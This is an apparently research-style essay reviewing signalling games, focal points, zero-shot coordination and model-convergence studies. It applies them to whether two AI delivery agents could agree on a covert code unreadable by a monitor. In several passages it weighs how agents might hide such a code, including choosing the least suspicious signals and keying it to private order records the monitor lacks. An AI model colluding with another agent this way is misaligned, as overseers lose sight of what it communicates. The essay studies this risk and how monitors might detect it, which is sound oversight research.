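The tacit communication game isolates the step in which a detour becomes a signal. A sender and a receiver each have a goal square on a board, and only the sender knows where both goals are. The sender moves a token to their own goal by a route that should also tell the receiver where to go. Since the players have fixed roles, the receiver knows that the route is meant to be informative. De Ruiter, Noordzij and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the cognitive infrastructure of communication*, found that people were remarkably successful at this, especially when senders got feedback from receivers. Senders signalled through the parts of the movement that served no practical purpose.

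Buidze, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *Expectation violations signal goals in novel human communication*, measured how well different routes worked. They ran a version of the game with one group of 29 pairs and another of 31, for 120 rounds each. Pairs lost a point for every step, so senders had a reason to keep their routes short.

| Sender's route | Receivers correct, first group | Receivers correct, second group |
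|---|---|---|
| Leaves the direct route to visit the receiver's goal | 87% | 88% |
| Zigzags between the receiver's goal and the next square | 63% | 76% |
| Passes through the receiver's goal without any special movement | 42% | 29% |

Receivers had the most trouble understanding the route that looked most like ordinary travel. This result roughly measures the conflict between being noticed by a partner and going unnoticed by a monitor. The comparison is imperfect because senders tended to choose the plainer routes when the receiver's goal lay on the direct path, and those rounds were harder anyway.

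Buidze and colleagues then modelled the senders' choices, assuming that people expect a moving token to continue in a straight line and to head for the sender's goal. In the model, a move's surprise is the negative base-2 logarithm of its expected probability, so a move with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and a move with a probability of one sixteenth has 4 bits. The simulated sender chooses surprising moves on the way to the receiver's goal, then takes the shortest route to its own goal. The model described about four in five senders better than simpler models that used only one of the two expectations. The receivers' pupils also widened more at steps that the model rated as more surprising.

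If this account is right, signalling may require less insight into the partner than it appears to. A sender would mainly need a good model of what normally happens and a reason to depart from it at the right moment. *Expectation violations as an effective alternative to complex mentalizing in novel communication* (2025) examines this possibility with human receivers and computer-simulated senders. Language models learn by predicting text, so they capture in detail what an ordinary message looks like. A monitor that uses a language model can therefore also calculate how unexpected a message is.

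### Conventions that form in a single exchange

Pairs in most of these games needed dozens of rounds to agree on meanings, but *Instantaneous Conventions* (Misyak, Noguchi and Chater, 2016) showed that people can sometimes agree on a new meaning immediately.

Two players look at the same scene from opposite sides. It contains three boxes, each holding either a banana, which they want, or a scorpion, which they don't. Only the sender can see inside. The sender can place tokens on the boxes, and the receiver can then open boxes with axes, one axe per box. In half the rounds, shadows on the ground show both players how many bananas there are. In the other half, a wall hides the shadows from the receiver.

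With one banana and one token, almost every sender put the token on the banana. In other rounds, both players could see from the shadows that there were two bananas and one scorpion, but the sender still had only one token, and the receiver had two axes. A token on a banana would identify only one of the two. A token on the scorpion would identify both, provided the receiver understood that it now meant "avoid this one". In the first experiment, 22 students played 64 rounds, with a new partner drawn at random each time. Senders put the token on the scorpion in 91% of the rounds with this setup. Most senders and receivers used the reversed meaning from the first round in which it made sense.

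In a second experiment, 16 senders and 16 receivers took part on different days, and nobody learned the outcome of any round. The table gives the share of rounds in which senders marked the scorpion. All the scenes have two bananas and one scorpion.

| Scene | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Two tokens, two axes | 2% | 0% |
| One token, two axes | 91% | 56% |
| One token, two axes, and a wall that hides the shadows from the receiver | 48% | 23% |
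| One token, one axe | 32% | 38% |

The reversal depended heavily on what the sender and receiver both knew. When a wall hid the shadows, the receiver couldn't know there were two bananas, and many senders went back to marking a banana. But in the first experiment nearly half still marked the scorpion, so senders didn't always allow for what the receiver couldn't see.

People could still agree without feedback, but much less often. In the second experiment, receivers opened both unmarked boxes in only 45% of the rounds that called for the reversed meaning. Some assumed the token marked a banana, and others hedged or opened nothing. Since the researchers matched senders and receivers at random, both would have used the reversed meaning in about a quarter of these rounds.

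An observer who saw only where the tokens went would find them on bananas in some rounds and on scorpions in others. To work out the rule, the observer would also need to see the shadows and the axes. Agents that could rely on facts a monitor lacks would have the same advantage, and might need no practice rounds for the monitor to study. However, Misyak and colleagues' players began with an obvious meaning to reverse, and everyone knew that the token was the signal.

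### Why outsiders understand less

Codes also become harder for outsiders to read as partners use them. Garrod, Fay and colleagues (2007) studied this in *Foundations of representation* with a game like Pictionary. Both players know the list of possible concepts, which includes some that are easy to confuse, such as "theatre" and "soap opera". One player draws a concept without using letters, and the other has to identify it. When the same concepts come up repeatedly, the drawings become simpler and look less and less like what they stand for.

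The drawings changed in this way only when players got feedback and could interact, not through repetition alone. The amount of interaction also affected how far the drawings changed. In *Can iterated learning explain the emergence of graphical symbols?*, Garrod compared the usual game with a version in which people learned the drawings from earlier players without interacting. Without interaction, the drawings did not become systematically simpler, and participants' drawings were less alike than in the usual game.

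People who had not taken part had trouble interpreting the drawings. Garrod and colleagues explain this as a shift of information from the drawing to the partners' memory of how they have used it. A few strokes remind a partner of an earlier, fuller picture that a newcomer never saw. A monitor would therefore learn the most from the early messages.

Even someone who hears everything from the start understands less than the person being addressed. In an experiment by Michael Schober and Herbert Clark, published in 1989, one person told another how to arrange twelve complicated figures, while a third heard every word and tried to arrange them too. All three were strangers with the same background information, but the listeners arranged the figures less accurately than the people being addressed.

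Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) attribute such results to collaboration. A speaker and an addressee refine a description until both think the addressee has understood it well enough. The addressee can ask "you mean the small metal thing shaped like an L?", and the speaker can rephrase. An overhearer cannot ask, and so may still be confused when they stop.

This effect gives two agents some protection from a monitor, but probably less than it gives two people from an eavesdropper. The overhearers in the 1989 study had to keep up with a conversation, whereas a monitor can store every message, reread them and compare them with what the agents did afterwards. If the monitor is allowed to alter messages, it can also change a suspected signal and check whether the receiver's behaviour changes, which comes close to asking a question.

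### How far the comparison goes

The players in these studies had much in common. Many were students at the same university, and all had human vision and habits of attention. In the game with the coloured squares, players chose red as their first colour more often than chance would predict, and Scott-Phillips and colleagues suggest that a shared human bias towards red helped pairs to agree. Language models might also share preferences, but not necessarily the same ones as people. Separate experiments on focal points test what people choose when they cannot exchange anything at all.

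Experimenters also gave the players a reason to look for signals. Players knew that they had a partner, that the two would win or lose together, and usually that the partner had read the same instructions. Even so, one of Galantucci's players spent most of an hour ignoring a pad whose only use was signaling. The customer's agent would have no such instructions and would have far more features of a message to consider. It would also get worse feedback. Players learned the result of each round within seconds and could play about 200 rounds in an afternoon, whereas a warehouse shortage might not show up in anyone's orders for a month.

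We also don't know whether AI systems read intentions into behaviour as people do. Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014), in *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, argue that humans, and probably only humans, can show that a behaviour is meant as a signal. According to *The evolution of communication*, communication elsewhere in nature begins with behaviour that already informs or influences others, and only later becomes a signal. These arguments concern animals and simple simulated agents, and predate current language models. Such models are trained on many descriptions of people hinting and taking hints, so they may have learned the skill, but only experiments with the models can settle whether they have.

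Most of these players had nothing to hide. They could circle a box five times to make sure that their partner noticed, and nobody lost points for being obvious. Clark and Edward Schaefer did study partners who tried to conceal what they were referring to from an overhearer, but those partners already shared a language. Five of Scott-Phillips's first twelve pairs failed even though they could be as conspicuous as they liked, so players who also had to hide their code from an observer would presumably do worse.

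## Choosing the same code without exchanging messages

Two agents would not need to negotiate a code if each could work out alone which code the other would choose. People can do this for simple choices. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described two people who have to meet in New York City but have not agreed on a place and cannot contact each other. Any place will do as long as both choose it. Most of the people Schelling asked in New Haven, Connecticut, chose Grand Central Station, where their trains arrive. The station was a focal point for them, as the hydrogen frequency is for radio astronomers. People who usually fly to New York might well have chosen somewhere else.

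### Picking and matching

A focal point need not be anyone's favourite. Someone asked to name any number might give a lucky one, but someone trying to name the same number as a stranger does better to look for one that is unique in an obvious way, such as 1. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, compared people who simply picked an answer with people who tried to match a partner. The two groups' answers differed, as Schelling had expected, but on relatively few questions. Even those differences may have arisen because people who tried to match were mistaken about what others would like.

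Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2008), in *Explaining Focal Points*, tested two accounts of how people match each other's choices. In cognitive hierarchy theory, players share beliefs about which option people are drawn to before thinking, and choose that option. In team reasoning, players look for the way of choosing that would serve both of them best if both used it. To separate the accounts, the researchers had another group guess what someone else would choose. If people match only by predicting each other, those trying to match should do about as well as those guessing.

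The usual measure of success is the coordination index, which is the chance that two randomly drawn players have chosen the same option. If *n* players choose, and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, the index is

the sum over all options of *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1), divided by *n*(*n* − 1).

Suppose ten people choose among five days of the week. Six choose Saturday, two choose Sunday, one chooses Monday, one chooses Friday, and nobody chooses Wednesday. The index is (6 × 5 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9) = 32/90, or about 0.36. Multiplying by the number of options gives a normalised index of 1.78. Random choices would average 1, and unanimous choices would score 5.

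Bardsley and colleagues ran one set of 14 questions in Amsterdam and another in Nottingham. In Amsterdam, people averaged 1.27 on the normalised index when they guessed what someone else had picked and 1.85 when they tried to match a partner, which fits team reasoning. In Nottingham the averages were 1.98 and 2.18, so prediction could account for most of the success. People seem to use both methods, so an agent may expect its partner to use one when the partner is using the other.

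### How language models choose

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on both sets of questions. The main analysis pools seven models with downloadable weights: three Llama models from Meta, two Qwen models from Alibaba and two GPT-oss models from OpenAI. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders.

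The pooled models agreed with one another more than people did when told simply to pick. Their lead shrank when they were told to guess or match. They remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly beat them on the Nottingham ones.

Models from a single family agreed with each other more than models in the mixed pool did, because their answers varied less. The table gives the average normalised index for people and for the larger Llama and Qwen models.

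| Questions and task | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, match | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, match | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Aharon and colleagues write that people still outperform single model families at guessing and matching in Nottingham, but these averages show the families level with people or slightly ahead. The models get most of their score by giving similar answers whether or not they have a partner, rather than by trying to coordinate. In Nottingham, people gained 0.98 when they tried to match instead of just picking, while Llama gained 0.29 and Qwen 0.15.

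That is useful for copies of one model, but it helps independently built models only if their habits happen to agree. A pooled index can hide a lack of agreement between groups. If five people all choose money and five models all choose chocolate, the pooled index is 40/90, or 0.44, although no person ever matches a model. The mixed pool of seven models has the same problem. If each model contributes equally, about a third of randomly drawn pairs come from the same developer, and these pairs probably raise the average.

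The example of money and chocolate comes from a real question that offered champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy as a prize. People who tried to match overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly less than when they picked without trying to match. On a question about years, most people chose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number on the list. When Aharon and colleagues mixed answers from GPT-oss-120B with people's answers to the Nottingham matching questions, the index was 0.87 lower than for people alone.

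Instructions could narrow the gap. When the researchers told models to answer as a person from Nottingham would, Llama's matching score rose to 2.66 and Qwen's to 2.31. On a question about times of the week, nearly all the answers became Saturday night. However, the instruction told every model which kind of focal point to look for, and agents starting from scratch would also have to choose the kind independently.

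Raising the GPT-oss models' reasoning setting from low to medium or high did not improve matching and sometimes made it worse. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long rationale and then chose the first option on the list. This rule was of little use because the researchers had shuffled the list, but it would work better for two agents reading one document in the same order. A more deliberate agent may therefore not be better at finding the shared answer, although this evidence comes from one family of models and these particular questions.

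Aharon and colleagues also tested a bargaining game in which two players each assign discs on a board to one player or the other. If they agree on a disc, its new owner gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. GPT-oss-120B played much like a simple strategy that gives each disc to the nearer player, an obvious rule that both players can see. With human partners, it earned about 61 points in total, compared with 51 for two people. The larger GPT-oss model did better than the smaller one, but again extra reasoning did not raise the payoffs.

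In a third test, models used maps to predict where 65 missing hikers had been found. Directing the models' attention to prominent terrain reduced the average error by only 11 metres overall, but by about 170 metres out of 2,580 when the hiker had ended up near a landmark. We can learn little about matching from this test, because a lost hiker isn't necessarily trying to choose the place searchers will choose.

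A code can also be a focal point. If four warehouses and four signals each have a familiar order, the code that pairs them in order stands out among the 24 possible codes. But Galantucci's players numbered the same four rooms in different orders, so even a familiar idea like numbering can lead to different codes.

### When nothing stands out

All these focal points depend on labels such as "money" or "2000". Researchers who train agents from scratch have studied the harder case, in which the options have no meaningful labels. An agent usually learns a cooperative game by self-play, practising with a copy of itself. The copies can settle on any convention that works, and a separate training run may settle on a different one. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that learn to avoid collisions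 by swerving left or right. Each robot does well with its training partner, but robots from separate runs crash half the time.

The same argument applies to codes, such as the 24 possible ones for the four warehouses. If no signal is easier to send or stands out in any other way, swapping two signals for both sender and receiver gives a code that works equally well. A training method that treats all signals alike is therefore equally likely to produce either code, and greater intelligence would not help two systems choose the same one.

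In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) looked for strategies that would survive such swaps. In their example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score a point if they pull the same one. If the levers are identical, they can expect 0.1 points. If one lever is worth only 0.9 points, and they choose at random among the other nine, they can expect 1/9 of a point, or about 0.11. But the 0.9 lever is the only one that either player can single out, so they can both choose it and score 0.9 for certain. Self-play would never choose that lever, because two copies trained together can always agree on one worth a full point.

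Other-Play builds this reasoning into training. The designer lists the relabellings that leave the game unchanged, and the program applies one at random to the partner in each practice game. The agent maximises the average score *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ, where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies. A convention that depends on an arbitrary label scores poorly on average, so the agent learns to avoid it.

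Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players can't see their own cards and depend on hints from their partners. The researchers shuffled the five colours during training, since swapping colours doesn't change the game. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 24.0 with their training partners but only 2.5 with agents from separate runs. Other-Play raised the score between separate runs to 15.3, and to 22.1 when the agents also learned to predict which cards were playable. Twenty members of a board game club also scored higher with an Other-Play agent, averaging 15.75 compared with 9.15 with a self-play agent.

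Shuffling colours did not remove every private convention. One agent used a hint about any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card. This convention survives shuffling because it treats all colours alike.

Treutlein and colleagues later showed that Other-Play has a more basic gap, because it can leave several equally good but incompatible solutions. Suppose two players have two levers to choose from, have just pulled the same one, and must choose again. "Both repeat" and "both switch" each guarantee another match, and neither depends on how the levers are labelled, but a player who repeats will fail to match one who switches. Treutlein and colleagues proved that adding a shared tie-breaking rule solves the problem as Hu and colleagues had posed it. They concluded from this that the problem was badly posed, because an arbitrary shared rule is the kind of prior agreement that the agents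 were supposed to do without.

### Cheap signals for common meanings

When some signals take more effort to send than others and some meanings come up more often, one code can be better than all the others. Suppose a sender has three meanings, A, B and C, which come up 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and three signals, which take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort to send. The six possible one-to-one codes all differ in average effort.

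| Cost of signal for A | Cost for B | Cost for C | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |

The best code gives the signal that takes the least effort to the most common meaning, and the one that takes the most effort to the rarest. If a more common meaning has a signal that takes more effort than a rarer meaning's signal, swapping the two reduces the average effort by the difference in frequency multiplied by the difference in effort. Such a swap turns the second code in the table into the first and saves (0.3 − 0.1) × (3 − 2) = 0.2. Two agents who know the effort and frequencies, and both want the code with the least average effort, will choose the same one without exchanging a message.

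Both inequalities are necessary. If every signal costs 2, all six codes cost 2 on average. If the signals cost 1, 2 and 3 but the meanings are equally likely, all six codes again cost 2 on average. If only two signals tie, with costs of 1, 2 and 2, the agents agree on the signal for A but have to guess how the partner assigns the other two. They will always succeed for A and succeed half the time for B and C, for an average success rate of 80%.

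Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, tested the principle with small neural networks. A sender had five meanings of unequal frequency and 17 actions. One action carried the smallest penalty, and the other 16 fell into four groups of four, with the same penalty within each group. The best approach was to treat all actions with the same penalty as one signal, which the networks had to discover for themselves. The researchers trained several pairs, looked for relabellings that turned one pair's code into another's, and used them in a new round of Other-Play training. They repeated the process until agents did as well with agents they hadn't trained with as with their own partners.

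Agents that had not trained together succeeded 24% of the time after plain self-play and 93% of the time after training with the new method. The researchers then removed the unequal costs, the unequal frequencies, or both.

| Signals | Meanings equally likely | Meanings unequally likely |
|---|---|---|
| All cost the same | 20% | 27% |
| Costs differ | 20% | 93% |

With five equally likely meanings, random guessing would score 20%. In the unequal case, a receiver who always named the most common meaning would score 44%, so a score of 27% is not evidence of a shared code. These results are the clearest experimental support for the symmetry argument.

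An earlier study, *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (Bullard, Meier and colleagues, 2020), shows that the solution can be fragile when the signals are more complicated. In it, simulated robot arms were trained to communicate by moving their joints. Training penalized movements more when they took more energy, and some meanings were more common than others. Pairs that had trained together communicated almost perfectly, but receivers did not immediately understand senders they had not trained with. The arms could move in many ways, and the receivers did not discover that energy was the feature that mattered. Training could also stop at a code in which two of the rarer meanings were in the wrong order by energy.

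Some of the delivery agents' warehouses may well run short more often than others. It is less clear how the agents would rank signals, since one ordinary word takes about as much effort as another. They could rank signals by how suspicious they look and use the least suspicious one for the most common meaning. But they would have to consider the same set of signals and rank them in the same order.

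### Teaching a code at the first meeting

Agents can also learn to establish a new code at each meeting, instead of using a fixed one from training. In *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, Cope and Schoots (2021) tried this with three possible observations and five symbols. A teacher agent and a student agent first saw each observation together, while the teacher sent a symbol. Then the teacher alone saw one of the observations and sent a symbol, and the student had to identify the observation.

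Agents that trained normally ignored the teacher's lesson and memorised a fixed code. They scored 100% when paired with themselves but only 39% with agents they had not trained with, when chance was 33%. The researchers then shuffled the symbols at random for each training game, so that a memorised code was useless. This raised the score with unfamiliar agents to 96%. Randomly changing 30% of the teacher's symbols worked slightly better, at 98%. Changing all of them cut the score to 49%, because the teacher never learned to use a different symbol for each observation.

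Three examples were enough because both sides saw the same observations and had the same information about which symbols counted and when the lesson ended. The agents were also trained by the same method, as were the strangers in the experiments by Hu and colleagues and by Bullard and colleagues, although Hu and colleagues used four slightly different network designs. These agents were trained separately but not independently built. All this work used small networks and predates current language models. Language models have learned what words mean and what people tend to choose, which gives them focal points that the small networks lacked. Still, in the lamp game, GPT-5.2 called "dog" the natural reading of a signal that Gemini 3 Pro had used for "cat", so one model's natural choice may not match its partner's.

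### A code that strangers can guess

When agents choose a code without exchanging messages, keeping it secret is harder than agreeing on it. If two agents can derive the code from public knowledge, a monitor with the same knowledge and a similar way of reasoning can derive it too.

Suppose the sender, receiver and monitor each choose a code independently, with the same tendencies. The receiver and the monitor then have the same chance of choosing the sender's code, and this chance is called the coordination index. If the choices are distributed like the days of the week in the earlier example, each matches the sender's code about 36% of the time. The receiver has to act on one reading, but the monitor can store the message and try the two most popular codes, which together cover eight senders in ten. The monitor would still need some way to check the readings, such as a record of which warehouses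 later ran short.

The robot arms provide a direct test, because Bullard and colleagues trained an outside observer on some senders and then tested it on others, without letting it practise with any of them. When the observer was given the energy of each movement, it identified which of two meanings was sent with at least 97% accuracy, compared with 67% for always naming the more common one. With ten meanings, its best result was 61%, compared with 34% for always naming the most common. The observer understood less than the senders' own partners did because part of each code was arbitrary, and a receiver meeting the sender for the first time would not know that part either.

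A monitor can guess the code only if the same choices stand out to it as to the agents. A human reviewer might never think of choosing 1979 because it is prime, but a monitor that asked several language models the same question would soon find that answer. Guessing becomes harder if the two agents have something in common that the monitor's own models lack, such as similar internal representations. Whether independently built models are that similar is a separate question.

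Private information offers the agents a better chance. The supplier's and customer's agents may both have access to years of orders between their companies, while the monitor reads only their messages. A code based on those records could be obvious to both agents but hard for the monitor to work out. Misyak's players similarly used shadows on the ground to interpret tokens, whose meaning an observer could not work out from the tokens alone. The records would serve as a key that neither agent had to send. The agents would still have to choose the same records and use them in the same way without discussing it, and they would lose their advantage if the monitor could read the records too.

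## What separately trained AI models already have in common

Two companies can train their models separately and still produce similar ones. Both models learn from text in the same human languages, and much of that text probably comes from the same public websites, books and code. Most developers also use similar network designs and training methods. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) adds that AI researchers share certain preferences, such as wanting systems to reason like people and favouring designs that suit the available hardware. Some developers also train new models partly on text that older models wrote, which can pass on the older models' phrasing and mistakes.

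### Shared mistakes and similar answers

Developers rarely publish full lists of their training text, so outsiders must judge how much two models have in common from their behavior. Wrong answers are useful evidence, because two models that both answer correctly may both know the answer. If two models err at random on a four-option question, they will choose the same wrong option a third of the time.

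When real models get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. In a legal test of 15 models, described in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two related Llama models from Meta agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong in one collection of tests. In the same collection, a Google model and a model from the company Writer agreed on 99.87%, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. The developer's name is therefore an unreliable guide to a model's independence. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors.

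Some of this agreement may come from habits such as preferring the first option. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) accounted for such habits when it compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 questions. One of its comparisons had only 12 shared wrong answers, and the result was not statistically significant.

Models also resemble each other in their responses to open-ended requests, which have no single correct answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 responses to the same request from each of 25 models, then examined the 50 most similar responses. On average, these came from about eight models. All 50 might have come from one model if each model had a completely distinct style, while about 22 models would have contributed if the models were indistinguishable. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that answers to the same request can look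 alike even when they express different ideas. It found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas passed the original study's similarity threshold. The original study's pairs passed two to three times as often, so some resemblance probably remains, but it is smaller than it first appeared.

Similarities like these give two agents common ground, but not a code. Many models choose the same wrong answer because the meaning of the question makes it tempting, but a signal with no meaning of its own gives them no such reason to link it to one warehouse rather than another.

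### Whether different models represent the world alike

Inside a model, a piece of text or an image becomes a long list of numbers, which researchers call an embedding or representation. The numbers from two models are not directly comparable, because each model arranges its lists in its own way. But researchers can check whether both models place the same items close together. A common measure takes the *k* nearest neighbours of each item in each model and calculates

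the average, over all items, of (number of neighbours in common) / *k*.

Suppose *k* is 3, and one model places "warehouse" nearest to "depot", "store" and "factory", while another places it nearest to "depot", "store" and "barn". The models share two of the three neighbours, so "warehouse" scores 2/3.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could do more tasks were more alike. They also compared language models with vision models, using captions and the matching images, and found that better language models agreed more with vision models. They proposed that networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". They gave three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions. Agreement between language and vision models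 was well above the 0.01 or so expected from unrelated models, but it reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) has since narrowed the claim by showing that larger networks can score higher without being more alike. Some similarity measures rise as the lists of numbers representing each item get longer, even for unrelated models. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items so that they no longer corresponded across models, and counted only agreement beyond what the shuffled data produced. Most of the evidence for convergence in overall geometry then disappeared. Models still agreed on which items were neighbours,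 but not on how far apart those neighbours were.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues in response that the agreement isn't limited to close neighbours. The researchers connected all the items in each model by the shortest possible set of links and found that the models shared many of these links. Like Gröger and colleagues, they found much less agreement when the distances also had to match. What two models share therefore depends on the test. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) develops this point into a general theory.

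The sharpest criticism concerns text and images. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the neighbour test with more items, and the score between a language model and a vision model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. A larger collection contains closer matches for every item, so the ten nearest neighbours test finer distinctions. The two models shared broad categories but organised the details differently.

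Two agents that both work with text have more in common. Koepke and colleagues also gave six language models from different families descriptions of the same images, and compared how the models ranked the distances between items of the same category. The correlations were between 0.94 and 0.98. This suggests that separately trained language models organise the meaning of ordinary descriptions in very similar ways.

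### Translating between embedding spaces

If two models arrange meanings alike, it should be possible to work out which embedding in one corresponds to which in the other, even without examples of the same text in both. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a network to do this. They usually gave it a million embeddings from each of two models, made from different texts. The training rewarded the network for three things:

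- producing translations that a second network could not distinguish from real embeddings;
- recovering the original embedding after translating it there and back;
- preserving the relations between embeddings.

They then tested whether the correct embedding was the closest of 8,192 candidates to each translation. For pairs of text models with different underlying designs, it was the closest 82% to 100% of the time. Without translation, the success rate was about zero. The method worked less well on unfamiliar material, and for some pairs the success rate on medical records fell to 1%. It also needed a lot of data. One pair still reached 81% when the researchers cut one model's embeddings to 50,000, but only 1% when they cut them to 10,000.

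Three of the text models needed almost no translation between them because their embeddings were already close enough to match correctly at least 99% of the time. Different teams released these models, but all three build on BERT, an earlier language model from Google. So a common starting point can make two models far more compatible than a common language does.

The delivery agents could not use this method as it stands. They exchange text, so neither can see the other's embeddings, and the method needs tens of thousands of them. Somebody would also have to train the translator beforehand.

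### Why similar representations do not supply a code

Even perfect translation wouldn't give the agents a code. Suppose both agents have identical representations of the four warehouses and of four ordinary phrases. If the warehouses are all equally far apart in the representation, and so are the phrases, all 24 ways to pair warehouses with phrases fit the geometry equally well. This is the same symmetry problem as in the lever game. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related philosophical objection that similar internal structure isn't enough to establish what the structure represents.

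Similar representations would help if each phrase were already closer in meaning to one warehouse than to the others. The sender could choose the phrase closest to the intended warehouse, and the receiver could choose the warehouse closest to that phrase. Rough agreement would be enough, since the receiver only has to distinguish four warehouses. But a monitor could guess such a code too, and if the representations of all capable models are becoming more alike, the monitor's are also becoming more like those of the sender and receiver.

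A working code also doesn't prove that its users share concepts. In a study summarised by Facebook, pairs of agents trained together on an image game developed signals that worked even for patches of visual noise. The agents relied on low-level similarities between images rather than recognising objects such as cats or couches, so looking for the names of objects would not have helped someone decode their signals.

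### Traits that pass through training data

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from another model through training data that seem to have nothing to do with the trait. Cloud and colleagues published the main study in *Nature* in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, used much the same procedure:

1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
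2. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers.
3. They trained a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without mentioning the animal.
4. They asked the student about its preferences in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

In one case, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

This effect may not give separately trained AI systems a covert channel, because it occurs mainly when teacher and student are the same model, according to Nature Asia's summary of the *Nature* study. The summary adds that the mechanism is unclear and that the traits were simple ones, such as favourite animals and trees. Nief and colleagues describe one hypothesis, that making a model more likely to produce one word also makes it more likely to produce certain unrelated ones. Copies of a model would share these accidental links with each other but not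 with a separately trained model.

The effect is also fragile. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in only 12.9% when Nief and colleagues removed the standard opening instructions it had seen during training. They had trained it with LoRA, which adds a small set of new parameters and leaves the rest unchanged, and the effect disappeared when they retrained all the parameters instead. They found the effect in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1. They could not check whether the same explanation holds for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning.

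Subliminal learning differs from communication between deployed agents. It changes the student's parameters through thousands of training examples, whereas the delivery agents would normally keep the same parameters while exchanging messages. It also transmits a general tendency rather than a new fact such as which warehouse will run short. This happens without the teacher choosing a signal or the student interpreting one.

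Training a model on another model's output might pass on hidden preferences along with the visible content, which could affect how much two agents have in common before they meet. Current evidence suggests that this happens mainly when the two models have the same starting point. Visible features such as wording, opinions and factual errors can transfer even without a shared starting point, because the student model can learn them directly from the text.

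### Invented vocabularies in matched and mixed pairs

The image game by Carmeli and colleagues tests more directly whether separate models would invent the same code. The sender and receiver each invented a private vocabulary for the same ten images. An uninformed observer, running on the same model as the receiver, read the message as ordinary language. Random guessing would again be right 10% of the time.

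The earlier figures were mainly for GPT-4o describing flags. Carmeli and colleagues also used Qwen2-VL and Pixtral as senders, and added everyday photographs and computer-generated scenes of simple solids. The table gives one average for the three pairs that used the same model as sender and receiver, and another for the six that used different models. No receiver had seen the sender's vocabulary.

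| Images | Same model, receiver | Same model, observer | Different models, receiver | Different models, observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 64% | 34% | 32% | 27% |
| Photographs | 58% | 25% | 15% | 17% |
| Simple solids | 45% | 19% | 20% | 18% |

Across all the images, receivers beat observers by about 30 percentage points when they were the same model as the sender, but by only 2 points when they were a different model. Inventing a vocabulary therefore gave independently built receivers almost no advantage. When GPT-4o described photographs, for example, Qwen2-VL beat its observer by 2 points and Pixtral beat its observer by 4.

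In one notable exception, GPT-4o described flags to Qwen2-VL and the receiver beat the observer by 16 points. Each score comes from 300 games and has a standard error of at most 2.9 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But in another mixed pair, with Pixtral describing photographs to Qwen2-VL, the observer beat the receiver by 10 points. Guessing at a private vocabulary can evidently work less well than reading the message as plain language.

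The advantage also varied among the matched pairs. On photographs it was 59 points for Pixtral but only 12 for GPT-4o, mainly because an uninformed GPT-4o could already identify 48% of the images. In a separate test, 15 people identified 31% of flags from GPT-4o's private descriptions, about the same as the average for four uninformed models.

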